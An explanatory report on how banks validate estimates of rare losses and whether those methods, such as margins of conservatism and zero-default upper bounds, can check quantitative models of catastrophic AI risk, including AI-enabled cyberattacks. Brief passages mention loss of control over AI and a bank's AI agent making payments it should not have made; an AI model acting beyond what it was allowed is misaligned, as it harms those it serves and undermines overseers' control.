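# Bank methods for validating rare-event estimates, applied to catastrophic AI risk

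## How do banks check estimates of events they have hardly ever seen?

Banks estimate how much money they may lose, and supervisors expect them to check those estimates. This is fairly simple for common losses. A bank with a million credit card customers sees missed payments every day and can compare them with its forecasts. Other losses are so rare that a bank has few or no past cases to compare. Governments and very safe companies hardly ever default (fail to pay what they owe), and most banks have never suffered a fraud or system failure large enough to ruin them. Banks still have to estimate these losses, and over the past two decades they and their supervisors have developed ways to check the estimates without waiting for the losses to happen.

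Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem when they estimate catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes or enables very large harm, from mass-casualty events up to human extinction. They have no past AI catastrophes to compare their estimates with. The banks' methods may help them, but that depends on what the methods do for banks and which assumptions they require.

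### Losses, capital and the 99.9% standard

The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, set out the basic reasoning in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying three estimates: the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, the amount owed at default, and the share of that amount the bank will fail to recover. A €1 million loan with a 1% probability of default and a 45% loss rate has an expected loss of €4,500 a year. Banks treat this as a cost of doing business and cover it through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside.

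Losses in a very bad year can be many times higher than expected. To cover them, a bank holds capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose any of theirs. A bank could in theory hold enough capital to survive the loss of every loan it has made, but the Committee considered this wasteful because such an event is so unlikely. Supervisors instead decide how often they will accept a bank's losses exceeding its capital, then calculate how much capital that requires.

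The Basel Committee set that level at 99.9% over one year, which means a bank would be expected to lose more than its capital once in a thousand years on average. The Committee said it chose such a high figure because some of the capital it counted absorbs losses less well, and because the estimates that banks feed into the calculation may be wrong. Part of the apparent safety is therefore an allowance for error in the estimates. Meeting the standard does not show that a bank's true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 a year, because nobody can watch one bank for long enough to find out.

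The calculation itself shows why a small estimate needs checking. Each bank supplies the probability of default in an average year (PD), and a formula converts it into the probability of default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse:

stressed PD = N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy. For large companies, R lies between 12% and 24% and falls as the PD rises. The formula turns a PD of 0.1% into a stressed PD of about 3.4%, and a PD of 1% into about 14%. For a one-year loan, capital is the loss rate multiplied by the gap between the stressed PD and the average PD the bank entered. With a loss rate of 45%, capital is roughly €1.50 per €100 lent at a PD of 0.1% and €5.90 at a PD of 1%. A bank that estimates a PD of 0.1% for borrowers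 whose true PD is 1% would hold about a quarter of the capital it needs.

Banks also hold capital against operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, failed systems and legal claims. Extreme operational losses are even harder to estimate, since a bank may have no loss of that size in its own records. According to *Capital Recalibration*, an overview of the US rules by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the largest American banks calculate this part of their capital under a framework that historically relied on their internal models.

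That is about to change in the United States. In March 2026, federal regulators proposed replacing the internal-model approaches to credit and operational risk with standard formulas, the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks would still use their own estimates for other purposes, such as pricing loans and setting limits, but the largest US banks would no longer use them to set their minimum capital. This is relevant to anyone borrowing the field's methods, because setting minimum capital is one of their most demanding uses.

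### What validation involves

Validation means checking whether a risk model is sound and reliable enough for a stated use. A risk model is the quantitative method, including any expert judgment in it, that produces a probability or size of loss. In April 2026 three US agencies issued new guidance on the subject: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had been in place since 2011 (Federal Reserve cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts.

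Reviewers can check a model's **conceptual soundness** even if the event it estimates has never happened. They examine how the developers built the model, including its assumptions, the choice of data, the qualitative judgments and the tests the developers ran. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, they may compare its results with those of other models.

**Outcomes analysis** compares a risk model's estimates with what happened. One form of it is back-testing, in which reviewers run the comparison on past data. If the gap is large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust the model or build a new one.

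In **ongoing monitoring**, banks check whether a model already in use still performs well as products, clients and markets change.

The agencies also say that the whole process needs "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a risk model changed. A reviewer who understands the model but reports to the person who built it may hesitate to criticise it, and an independent reviewer whom nobody has to listen to will change very little. The new guidance is looser about independence than the old. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

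Banks sometimes need to use a model's estimate before anyone has validated the model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept this in urgent cases if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations, tells the people who rely on the model about them, and considers controls such as a limit on its use.

The agencies note in the guidance that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to show how good that judgment is. This advice suits a model that forecasts credit card losses, where outcomes soon show whether an expert's adjustment was right. It is especially hard to apply to rare events, because banks rely on experts most where they have the least data, and those cases produce few outcomes to test the experts against.

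### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose two analysts disagree about the chance that a bank will fail in a given year. One puts it at 1 in 1,000, the Basel standard, and the other at 1 in 100. The bank then goes ten years without failing. If the risk is constant and each year is independent, the probability of that record is 99.0% under the first estimate (0.999^10) and 90.4% under the second (0.99^10). The record is likely under both estimates, so it does little to show which is right.

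| Clean years in a row | Probability if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 | Probability if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 4.9% |

Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should put about 52% on the lower one after the ten clean years. A statistician would need around 300 clean years to reject the higher estimate at the usual 5% level. By then the bank, its business and the economy would have changed so much that the early years would have little bearing on the present risk.

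A failure would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of at least one in ten years is nearly ten times as high under the second estimate as under the first. But that evidence would come too late for validation, since the bank holds capital to prevent a failure.

Estimates for credit portfolios are somewhat easier to check, because a bank can observe many borrowers at once. Suppose a bank has lent to 50 governments for ten years without a default, giving it 500 borrower-years of experience. If each government had a 1% chance of defaulting every year, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no defaults would be only 0.7%, so the bank could rule out that figure with some confidence. With a yearly default chance of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none is 61%, and with 0.01% it is 95%. The bank therefore cannot tell from its record which of these two lower figures is closer to the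 truth, although they differ by a factor of ten. In practice, a single crisis can hit many governments together, so the 500 borrower-years contain much less information than 500 independent ones would.

In *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005), a newsletter issued after banks raised concerns, the Basel Committee accepts that back-testing may not provide strong evidence when defaults are few, but it does not bar a bank from using its own estimates just because data are scarce. It suggests alternatives, such as grouping similar borrowers together, measuring defaults over several years and converting the result into a yearly rate, or comparing the bank's ratings with bond prices, which reflect what investors think of the same borrowers. Guidance on the subject is now part of the Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) guidelines.

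This flexibility has limits. The Basel Committee requires banks to base their estimates on historical experience and empirical evidence, not purely on judgment. It lets a bank use the substitutes to satisfy itself and its supervisor that its estimates are "reasonable". This is a lower standard than showing that they are accurate, but it is probably the highest a bank can meet for a portfolio with hardly any defaults.

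### Four tools for the gap

Among the methods that banks use when outcomes are too few, four look like candidates for estimates of catastrophic AI risk.

- A **margin of conservatism** is an amount that a bank adds to a risk estimate to cover the uncertainty that remains after it has corrected the biases it knows about.
- **Scenario elicitation** is a structured procedure for getting experts to state how likely and how severe described events are, which gives the bank an estimate where its loss records are empty.
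- A **reverse stress test** is an exercise in which a bank fixes a failure first, such as its own insolvency, and then asks which events would produce it.
- **Pooled incident data** are records of losses, failures or near misses that several organisations share, so that each of them can draw on more cases than its own.

Pooling adds evidence, while elicitation uses expert judgment where evidence is missing. A margin makes the estimate more cautious without adding evidence. A reverse stress test need not produce a probability, and it is useful for validation mainly because it can reveal a route to failure that the risk model left out.

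### The AI model and the risk model

The word "model" has two meanings here. An AI model is the system whose dangers somebody is estimating, and a risk model is the method that produces the estimate. Validation in the banking sense means checking the risk model. If a company wants to know how likely a new chatbot is to help somebody carry out a biological attack, the chatbot is the AI model. The risk model might combine the number of people who would attempt an attack, their chance of success with and without the chatbot, and the number of deaths that would follow. Even if engineers test at length whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, the company's estimate can still be poor, for example because somebody guessed the number of would-be attackers.

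SR 26-2 expressly excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies regard both as too new and fast-moving for this guidance. The OCC (2026) has since written a separate framework for examiners who look at how banks use such systems, under the heading "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers problems such as a bank's AI agent making a payment it should not have made, but not catastrophic risk to the wider world.

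The exclusion applies to AI models, but it does not settle how to treat a risk model about AI. In the guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A detailed risk model of AI-enabled attacks would closely match this definition. The agencies leave out simple arithmetic of the kind found in a spreadsheet, so an estimate of AI risk made by multiplying three guessed numbers would probably fall outside the definition, as would a single expert's opinion. Such estimates may need checking even more than a complex model does, but a reviewer has much less to examine.

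The guidance does not bind anyone in the AI industry, and it barely binds banks. The agencies say that it contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this change is deliberate, because examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law. The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they define the risk from a faulty model by its financial consequences. An AI developer could voluntarily adopt the same three-part validation, but it would have to decide for itself who has the independence and standing to challenge its estimates.

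## How are catastrophic AI risks estimated, and has any estimate been validated?

Researchers and AI companies assess catastrophic AI risk in at least four ways, some of which produce no risk estimate for a reviewer to validate.

### What there is to validate

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold an AI model back. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that developers had published for cyberattacks. For example, an AI model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A few developers used numbers, such as a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, but most used words like "meaningful" or "significant", which two reviewers could read differently. These thresholds describe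 what an AI model can do but give no probability that anyone will use the ability to cause harm, so a reviewer could check the ability tests but would have no risk estimate to validate.

Developers also write qualitative risk reports, which explain why they consider an AI model safe enough to use or release. Some build the report around a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Outsiders can check the reasoning, as METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, did with one of Anthropic's reports. However, a conclusion such as "the risk is low" is hard to prove wrong because it does not state how often to expect harm, or how much.

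An expert who gives an overall probability does make such a commitment, for example by saying that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century. But because this estimate is a single figure, a reviewer cannot tell which of the expert's assumptions to question.

Quantitative risk models divide the path from an AI model to real harm into parts and put a number on each. They are the nearest equivalent to the models that banks validate, because a reviewer can dispute one number or one connection without rejecting the whole estimate.

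### An estimate in six steps

One of the two leading methods comes mainly from SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in six steps, with cyberattacks as the main example.

The team begins by choosing scenarios. In the cyber case, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. It keeps a few that are plausible, that mostly resemble past attacks, and in which AI seems likely to make a difference.

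In the second step they break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They further divide the probability of success into the stages of an attack. If an attack needs every stage to work, this probability is the product of the stage probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous stage succeeded. Smaller parts are easier to estimate and show where an attack is most likely to fail. But experts who judge the parts separately may imagine different attacks, and the combined figure may then not match any attack that could happen.

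The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Murray and colleagues base it on past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews each scenario. They also tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was given to check, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test was very small, but it checked whether the review itself worked, and a bank could run the same kind of test.

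The fourth and fifth steps link the risk model to the abilities of particular AI models. In the fourth, the team chooses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. In the fifth, experts re-estimate each quantity, assuming attackers have an AI model that can complete every task up to a certain difficulty. They do this for about five difficulty levels, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The increase over the baseline is called uplift. No data directly connect benchmark scores with success in real attacks, so this part of the risk model relies on judgment.

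In the sixth step, the team combines the experts' answers. For each probability, it fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each expert's answers. Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit, so the team uses a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched over a wider range. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's curves, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

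An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 |
| Probability of success, stage 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Probability of success, stage 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Probability of success, stage 3 | 50% | 60% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $28.5 million |

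The expected damage nearly triples, even though none of the six inputs rises by more than a quarter. Small errors build up in the same way. If AI made no difference and the experts had overestimated every figure in the second column, their estimate would be nearly three times the true one.

The simulation's range describes how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. In banking terms, the method estimates the expected loss, while the Basel Committee's 99.9% standard concerns the loss in an exceptionally bad year. The highest thousandth of the simulated results is therefore not a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably understates the total where rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk. They recommend modelling those losses separately, which is the part an estimate of catastrophic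 risk needs most.

### What the cyberattack study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to the disruption of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. It compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical model that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks used.

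Expected damage with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI model. In some scenarios AI mainly added attackers or attempts, while in others it mainly made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by top state attackers and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. One reason was a judgment that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The other was a fault in the estimates: the baseline ranges were lopsided, with a few very high values that pulled up the average, while the ranges with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical, so the average dropped. Murray and colleagues found this fault by comparing the two sets of ranges and reading the reasons behind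 them, which did not require a record of real attacks. A bank's review of conceptual soundness should catch this sort of defect.

Most of the estimates of uplift came from an AI model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the team instructed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible figures. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. After the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'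 estimate.

This suggests that the figures for the remaining scenarios are too low, but only if the human experts were more accurate. There is no record of outcomes to check whether they were. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which threats defenders should deal with first.

### Estimating whether a threat crosses a threshold

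In the other leading method, Jackson and colleagues aim to estimate the probability that AI has pushed a threat past the point where it becomes intolerable, and their result need not be an amount of damage. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, to combine the parts of an attack, so the two methods share much of their mathematics.

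A network with two variables shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model writes phishing emails as well as an expert does. If it does, there is a 40% chance that phishing crosses the threshold, and if it does not, the chance is 5%. The overall probability of crossing the threshold is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. If testers then find that the model writes at expert level, the estimate rises to 40%. The calculation also works in reverse, so if investigators instead learn that phishing has crossed the threshold, the probability that the model writes at expert level rises from 30% to 0.12 / 0.155, or about 77%.

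Jackson and colleagues include defences such as email filters in their network, whereas the cyberattack study left out any response by defenders. But their example is only an illustration, and they have not used it to estimate a real threshold. They also point out that deciding what counts as intolerable is a matter for society, not statistics.

They accept that validating the network will be difficult because no objective data exist on when a risk becomes intolerable, and they think that asking experts whether they broadly agree with it would not be enough. They propose tests adapted from psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological traits. Reviewers would check whether the network matches known patterns of attack, whether it omits important variables and whether specialists think it measures the right thing. They would also compare its results with other evidence, such as exercises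 in which testers play the attacker, and check whether it predicts new incidents from earlier data. Only the last test is outcomes analysis, and it would use ordinary incidents, not catastrophes.

### No comparison with outcomes

Researchers behind both methods have since published the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) states that the field has no means of retrospective validation, its term for what banks call outcomes analysis. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes being modeled have not happened, and few near misses are well documented. So no estimate of catastrophic AI risk has passed outcomes analysis, which banks would normally apply to a forecast of credit card losses.

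Cybersecurity has better records than most of the other fields, but they are still poor. Sources disagree widely about how much damage an attack caused, and incident records often leave out AI's role. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers also have fewer attacks carried out without AI to use as a baseline.

Murray and colleagues say their methodology has been validated through extensive use on cyberattacks. That use shows that a team can carry out the six steps and get results that specialists find reasonable, but validation in banking means more than that. They acknowledge that two checks can agree and both be wrong. They would like to test single components of a risk model by publishing predictions before controlled trials. One of their risk models already gives a prediction that outsiders could look into. Once AI models can complete all the tasks in one of the benchmarks,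 each ransomware group should carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data, enough for security companies to notice. Even if this happened, it would be hard to tell whether AI was the cause, because AI models and patterns of attack are changing at the same time.

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say in the workshop paper is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five stages, and experts think the chance of success at each stage is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the stages are independent, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If the AI model is either good at all five stages or bad at all five, the average is (0.2^5 + 0.8^5) / 2, or about 16%, which is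 about five times as high even though the estimates for the individual stages are the same.

The six-step method avoids some of this problem because experts estimate each stage assuming the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation uses a single expert's answers. It still does not measure some links, such as how a better chance of success would probably attract more attackers. Including every link would take a lot of work, since a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of them.

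Estimates may also be too low because they leave out scenarios. The cyberattack study modelled nine scenarios out of hundreds of possible combinations, and for a loss of control over AI there is no past event to suggest what a complete list would include. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may therefore give something closer to a lower bound on the total risk. This is reasonable if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, but nobody can check that against outcomes either. An underestimate may do little harm when a company is choosing between two safeguards, but it matters much more when a regulator needs to know how high a risk could be to decide whether it is acceptable.

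### Substitutes for outcomes

Because there are no outcomes to test estimates against, the workshop participants proposed measures of a risk model's internal quality. One is sensitivity analysis, in which reviewers vary an input across its plausible range and see how much the result changes. For the invented AI-assisted attack in the table, varying the number of attackers from 60 to 240 moves expected damage from $14 million to $57 million. Varying the damage per successful attack from $200,000 to $240,000 moves it only from $26 million to $31 million. More research on the number of attackers would therefore be more useful than more research on the damage per successful attack.

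Reviewers can also check whether the ranking of the variables is stable, meaning that the order stays the same when other experts supply different figures. They can rank the variables using Shapley values, which divide a change among the factors that produced it. When a risk model only multiplies its inputs, and all of them rise, each input's share is the logarithm of its own growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. In the example, the probability of success accounts for 56% of the increase in damage, the numbers of attackers and attempts for 17% each, and the damage per success for 9%.

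These checks can expose a bad risk model. If a slight change to one guess completely changes the conclusion, nobody should rely on it. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence that a model is good, because a ranking can be stable while the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the true number of attackers is ten times what the experts think, both with and without AI. Expected damage with AI is then $285 million instead of $28.5 million, but every Shapley share is the same. Sensitivity analysis would show the problem only if the experts' range included the true number. Neither check can find a scenario that everyone forgot, and if all the experts make the same mistake, the results will still look stable. Jackson and colleagues accept that these properties do not guarantee that a risk model is accurate.

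### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. The modelling duty applies to providers of the most advanced models, those covered by the systemic-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and according to the workshop paper, there is no consensus on what they are.

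California has its own law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers of the most advanced AI models must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The office receives summaries of the assessments, according to the bill's digest, which CalMatters reproduces.

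The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such an AI model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives both thresholds, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also gives the damage figure. Fifty-one serious injuries without a death would meet the first threshold, although summaries often shorten it to "more than 50 deaths".

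California specifies the size of the disaster but describes its probability only as "foreseeable and material". A developer could judge a risk too small to be "material" without giving any probability, and a reviewer who disagreed would have no figure to test. For banks, the Basel Committee set the probability at one in a thousand a year and had each bank calculate the size of the loss. Aviation rules specify both severity and probability. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

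## Can a margin of conservatism be added to an AI risk estimate?

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk may be too low, and there is no record of outcomes from which to measure the error. One response is to raise the estimate to allow for error. European banks do this with their own risk estimates, under detailed rules that require more than choosing a higher number.

### Correct first, then add

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common rules for banks, set out the procedure in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). LGD, or loss given default, is the banks' term for the loss rate.

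A bank starts by listing the flaws in its data and methods. Where a flaw biases the estimate, the bank corrects the bias as far as it can. The correction may move the estimate up or down, and the bank must provide evidence that the new figure, called the best estimate, is more accurate. The bank then adds a margin, made up of three parts, for the uncertainty that remains.

- **Category A** covers flaws in data and methods, such as missing default dates, outdated ratings, or records from other banks whose customers may be different.
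- **Category B** covers changes that make the past a poorer guide, such as looser lending standards, a new bankruptcy law, or a decision that the bank has taken but that does not yet show in its data. It also takes in any other source of additional uncertainty.
- **Category C** is the general estimation error. Even a bank with perfect records has observed only a limited number of borrowers, so its default rate partly reflects chance.

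Suppose a bank's records show that 0.80% of borrowers default each year, but an old definition of default missed some of them. The bank corrects for this and gets a best estimate of 1.00%. It then adds 0.10 percentage points under category A because the correction is approximate, 0.15 under B because it has begun lending to riskier customers, and 0.20 under C. The final PD is 1.45%.

The EBA requires banks to add the three parts together, which gives 0.45 points. If the errors were independent, they would rarely all be large at once, and a statistician would take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.27 points. The EBA did not assume independence because the corrections for A and B can affect the general error, and because it wanted a simple rule that every bank would apply in the same way. With three parts, adding makes the margin at most about 1.7 times as large as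 it would be under independence.

Category C must always be above zero, and A and B can never be negative, so a margin cannot lower the estimate. A bank can reduce A and B as it repairs its data, and it has a reason to make the repairs because a lower PD means it must hold less capital. Even with a margin, the EBA requires banks to plan to fix the flaws within a reasonable time and to consider whether the adjustments have become so large that they distort the estimate.

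Banks use the figure with the margin to calculate capital. For internal purposes they may use the best estimate without it, if they can justify doing so.

### Why the EBA wants to simplify the procedure

In February 2026, after almost ten years' experience with the guidelines, the EBA proposed changes in a discussion paper, *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework*. For categories A and B, it suggested an optional fallback for cases where a bank would find it complex to quantify each component or would risk counting the same uncertainty twice. It said the work involved may not always be in proportion to the uncertainty. The EBA described its views as preliminary and invited comments until 10 May.

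It also proposed standardising category C, because banks calculate it so differently that their results are hard to compare. For portfolios with few defaults, some methods give counterintuitive or overly conservative results. These portfolios most resemble catastrophic AI risk, so AI researchers would be using the procedure where it works least well.

Margins may also explain part of the variation between banks' estimates. The EBA (2026) says they do in the summary of its June report on those estimates, but in the analysis it only lists margins as a possible cause to study over the next few years. Among banks that use the advanced approach for large companies, the average PD ranged from 0.38% at the 10th percentile of banks to 2.42% at the 90th. Some banks have riskier borrowers than others, but when the EBA grouped banks by their average default rate over ten years, the PDs in different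 groups still overlapped widely.

### A margin when nothing has happened

If a bank has never had a default in a portfolio, its observed default rate is zero, so nearly the whole estimate has to come from the margin. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2004) proposed a method for this case, based on how high the probability of default could be before a record with no defaults became surprising.

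If each of n borrowers has the same PD, p, and they default independently, the chance of seeing no defaults is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1 minus the chosen confidence level and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/n)

If 800 borrowers go a year without a default, the 95% upper bound on their probability of default (PD) is 0.37%. At any higher PD, a year without defaults would happen less than 5% of the time. Concluding that the PD has a 95% chance of being below 0.37% would also require an assumption about how likely each PD was before anyone saw the record.

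In practice defaults are not independent, so a clean year may only mean that the economy was doing well. Pluto and Tasche allow for this by averaging the chance of a clean record over all possible states of the economy, y:

1 − confidence = average over y of { 1 − N[ (G(p) − √R × y) / √(1 − R) ] }^n

N, G and R have the same meanings as in the Basel formula, and y follows a standard normal distribution. Setting R to 12%, the lowest value the Basel Committee uses for large companies, raises the 95% bound from 0.37% to 1.31% for the same record.

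| Confidence level | Bound if borrowers are independent | Bound with 12% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| 75% | 0.17% | 0.40% |
| 95% | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 5.29% |

Raising the confidence level from 50% to 99.9% multiplies the bound by about ten for independent borrowers and by 35 for correlated ones. The data don't determine the right level. For the independent case, Pluto and Tasche suggest that levels below 95% seem more appropriate, but they say this is a matter of intuition.

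### The same calculation for AI developers

Suppose five AI developers have each worked for three years without causing a catastrophe. If each year of each developer's work counts as an independent trial, there are 15 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe is 18% a year for each developer. But the developers may not be independent, because they use similar training methods and a way around one company's safeguards may work on another's. If all five would have a catastrophe in the same year or not at all, there are only three independent trials, and the bound rises to 63%.

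Both figures are upper bounds, not estimates of how dangerous AI is, and they are high because the record is short. A yearly risk of 63% is the highest that would still leave a 5% chance of three years in a row without a catastrophe. Even if one of the five developers had caused a catastrophe in one of those years, the bound for 15 independent trials would rise only from 18% to 28%.

A developer could get a much smaller number by choosing a smaller unit of exposure (what counts as one trial), such as an AI model release or even a conversation with a user. The table shows the results for the same three clean years, assuming the trials are independent and their number stays the same each year. The figures for releases and conversations are invented.

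| One trial | Clean trials | 95% bound per trial | Bound for the whole industry in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 3 | 63% | 63% |
| One developer for a year (5 developers) | 15 | 18% | 63% |
| One developer for a year (15 developers) | 45 | 6.4% | 63% |
| One model release (60 a year) | 180 | 1.7% | 63% |
| One conversation (1 billion a day) | 1.1 trillion | 1 in 370 billion | 63% |

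Using smaller trials lowers the risk per trial but raises the number of trials in a year by the same factor, so the annual risk doesn't change. Even a bound of 1 in 370 billion per conversation is compatible with a 63% chance of catastrophe next year.

Even the number of developers depends partly on how "developer" is defined. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it. Counting 15 companies instead of 5 cuts the bound per developer by almost two-thirds but leaves the bound for the industry unchanged.

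The unit of exposure affects the yearly figure when exposure is growing. Suppose the number of conversations doubles every year and the risk per conversation is constant. If the first year counts as one unit of exposure, the three years without a catastrophe contain 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, and the next year alone will contain 8. The 95% upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe in that next year is then 1 − 0.05^(8/7), or 97%. Counting calendar years instead would give 63%.

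The best unit is the one that the danger grows with, which differs between threats. For biological attacks, it might be the number of people who would attempt one and have access to a capable AI model. For loss of control, it might be the number of AI agents working with access to important systems. Nobody has the data to show that either choice is right. The calendar year for the whole industry is a sensible default because it doesn't require assuming that developers, models or users are independent of each other, though it still treats the years as alike. A company deciding whether to release its own AI model needs a figure for that model, and would have to explain why the clean records of other models count as evidence about it.

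Pluto and Tasche's treatment of rating grades suggests that clean records from other groups often should not count when estimating a group's risk. In their example, none of the 800 borrowers has defaulted, and the borrowers fall into three grades: 100 in the safest, 400 in the middle and 300 in the riskiest. They assume that the ranking is correct, so the safest grade's probability of default can be no higher than the other grades'. The most cautious assumption is that all three probabilities are equal, which lets the bank use all 800 records for the safest grade. For the riskiest grade, it can use only that grade's 300 records, which give an upper bound of 0.99% on the probability of default.

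If a new AI model is at least as dangerous as the older ones, it corresponds to the riskiest grade. A low risk estimate for it can therefore be based only on its own record, though that record, if clean, could also support a low estimate for the older models. On the day of its release it has no record, so the upper bound on its risk is 100%.

The method can carry over to AI, but for now it rules out only extremely high risks. Lowering the bound for the whole industry to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. A useful estimate has to come from another source, such as a quantitative risk model, and the margin then has to cover the errors in that model.

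### Where to add the margin in a risk model

The three categories fit AI risk models fairly well. In the study of AI-enabled cyberattacks by Murray and colleagues, category A would include using benchmark scores to represent success in real attacks. Category B would include the release of a more capable AI model or a change in its safeguards. Category C is harder to define. Experts can share a mistake, so the spread of a few experts' answers is not the same as sampling error.

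The rule about correcting known bias first is also useful, although a team can follow it only in part. Researchers can fix the lopsided ranges that made some attacks seem less damaging with AI. The gap between the human and simulated experts, which could be more than tenfold, is harder to correct because nobody knows which group was more accurate. That gap would have to go into the margin, which might then be larger than the estimate. By the EBA's standard, a margin of that size is a reason to question the whole risk model.

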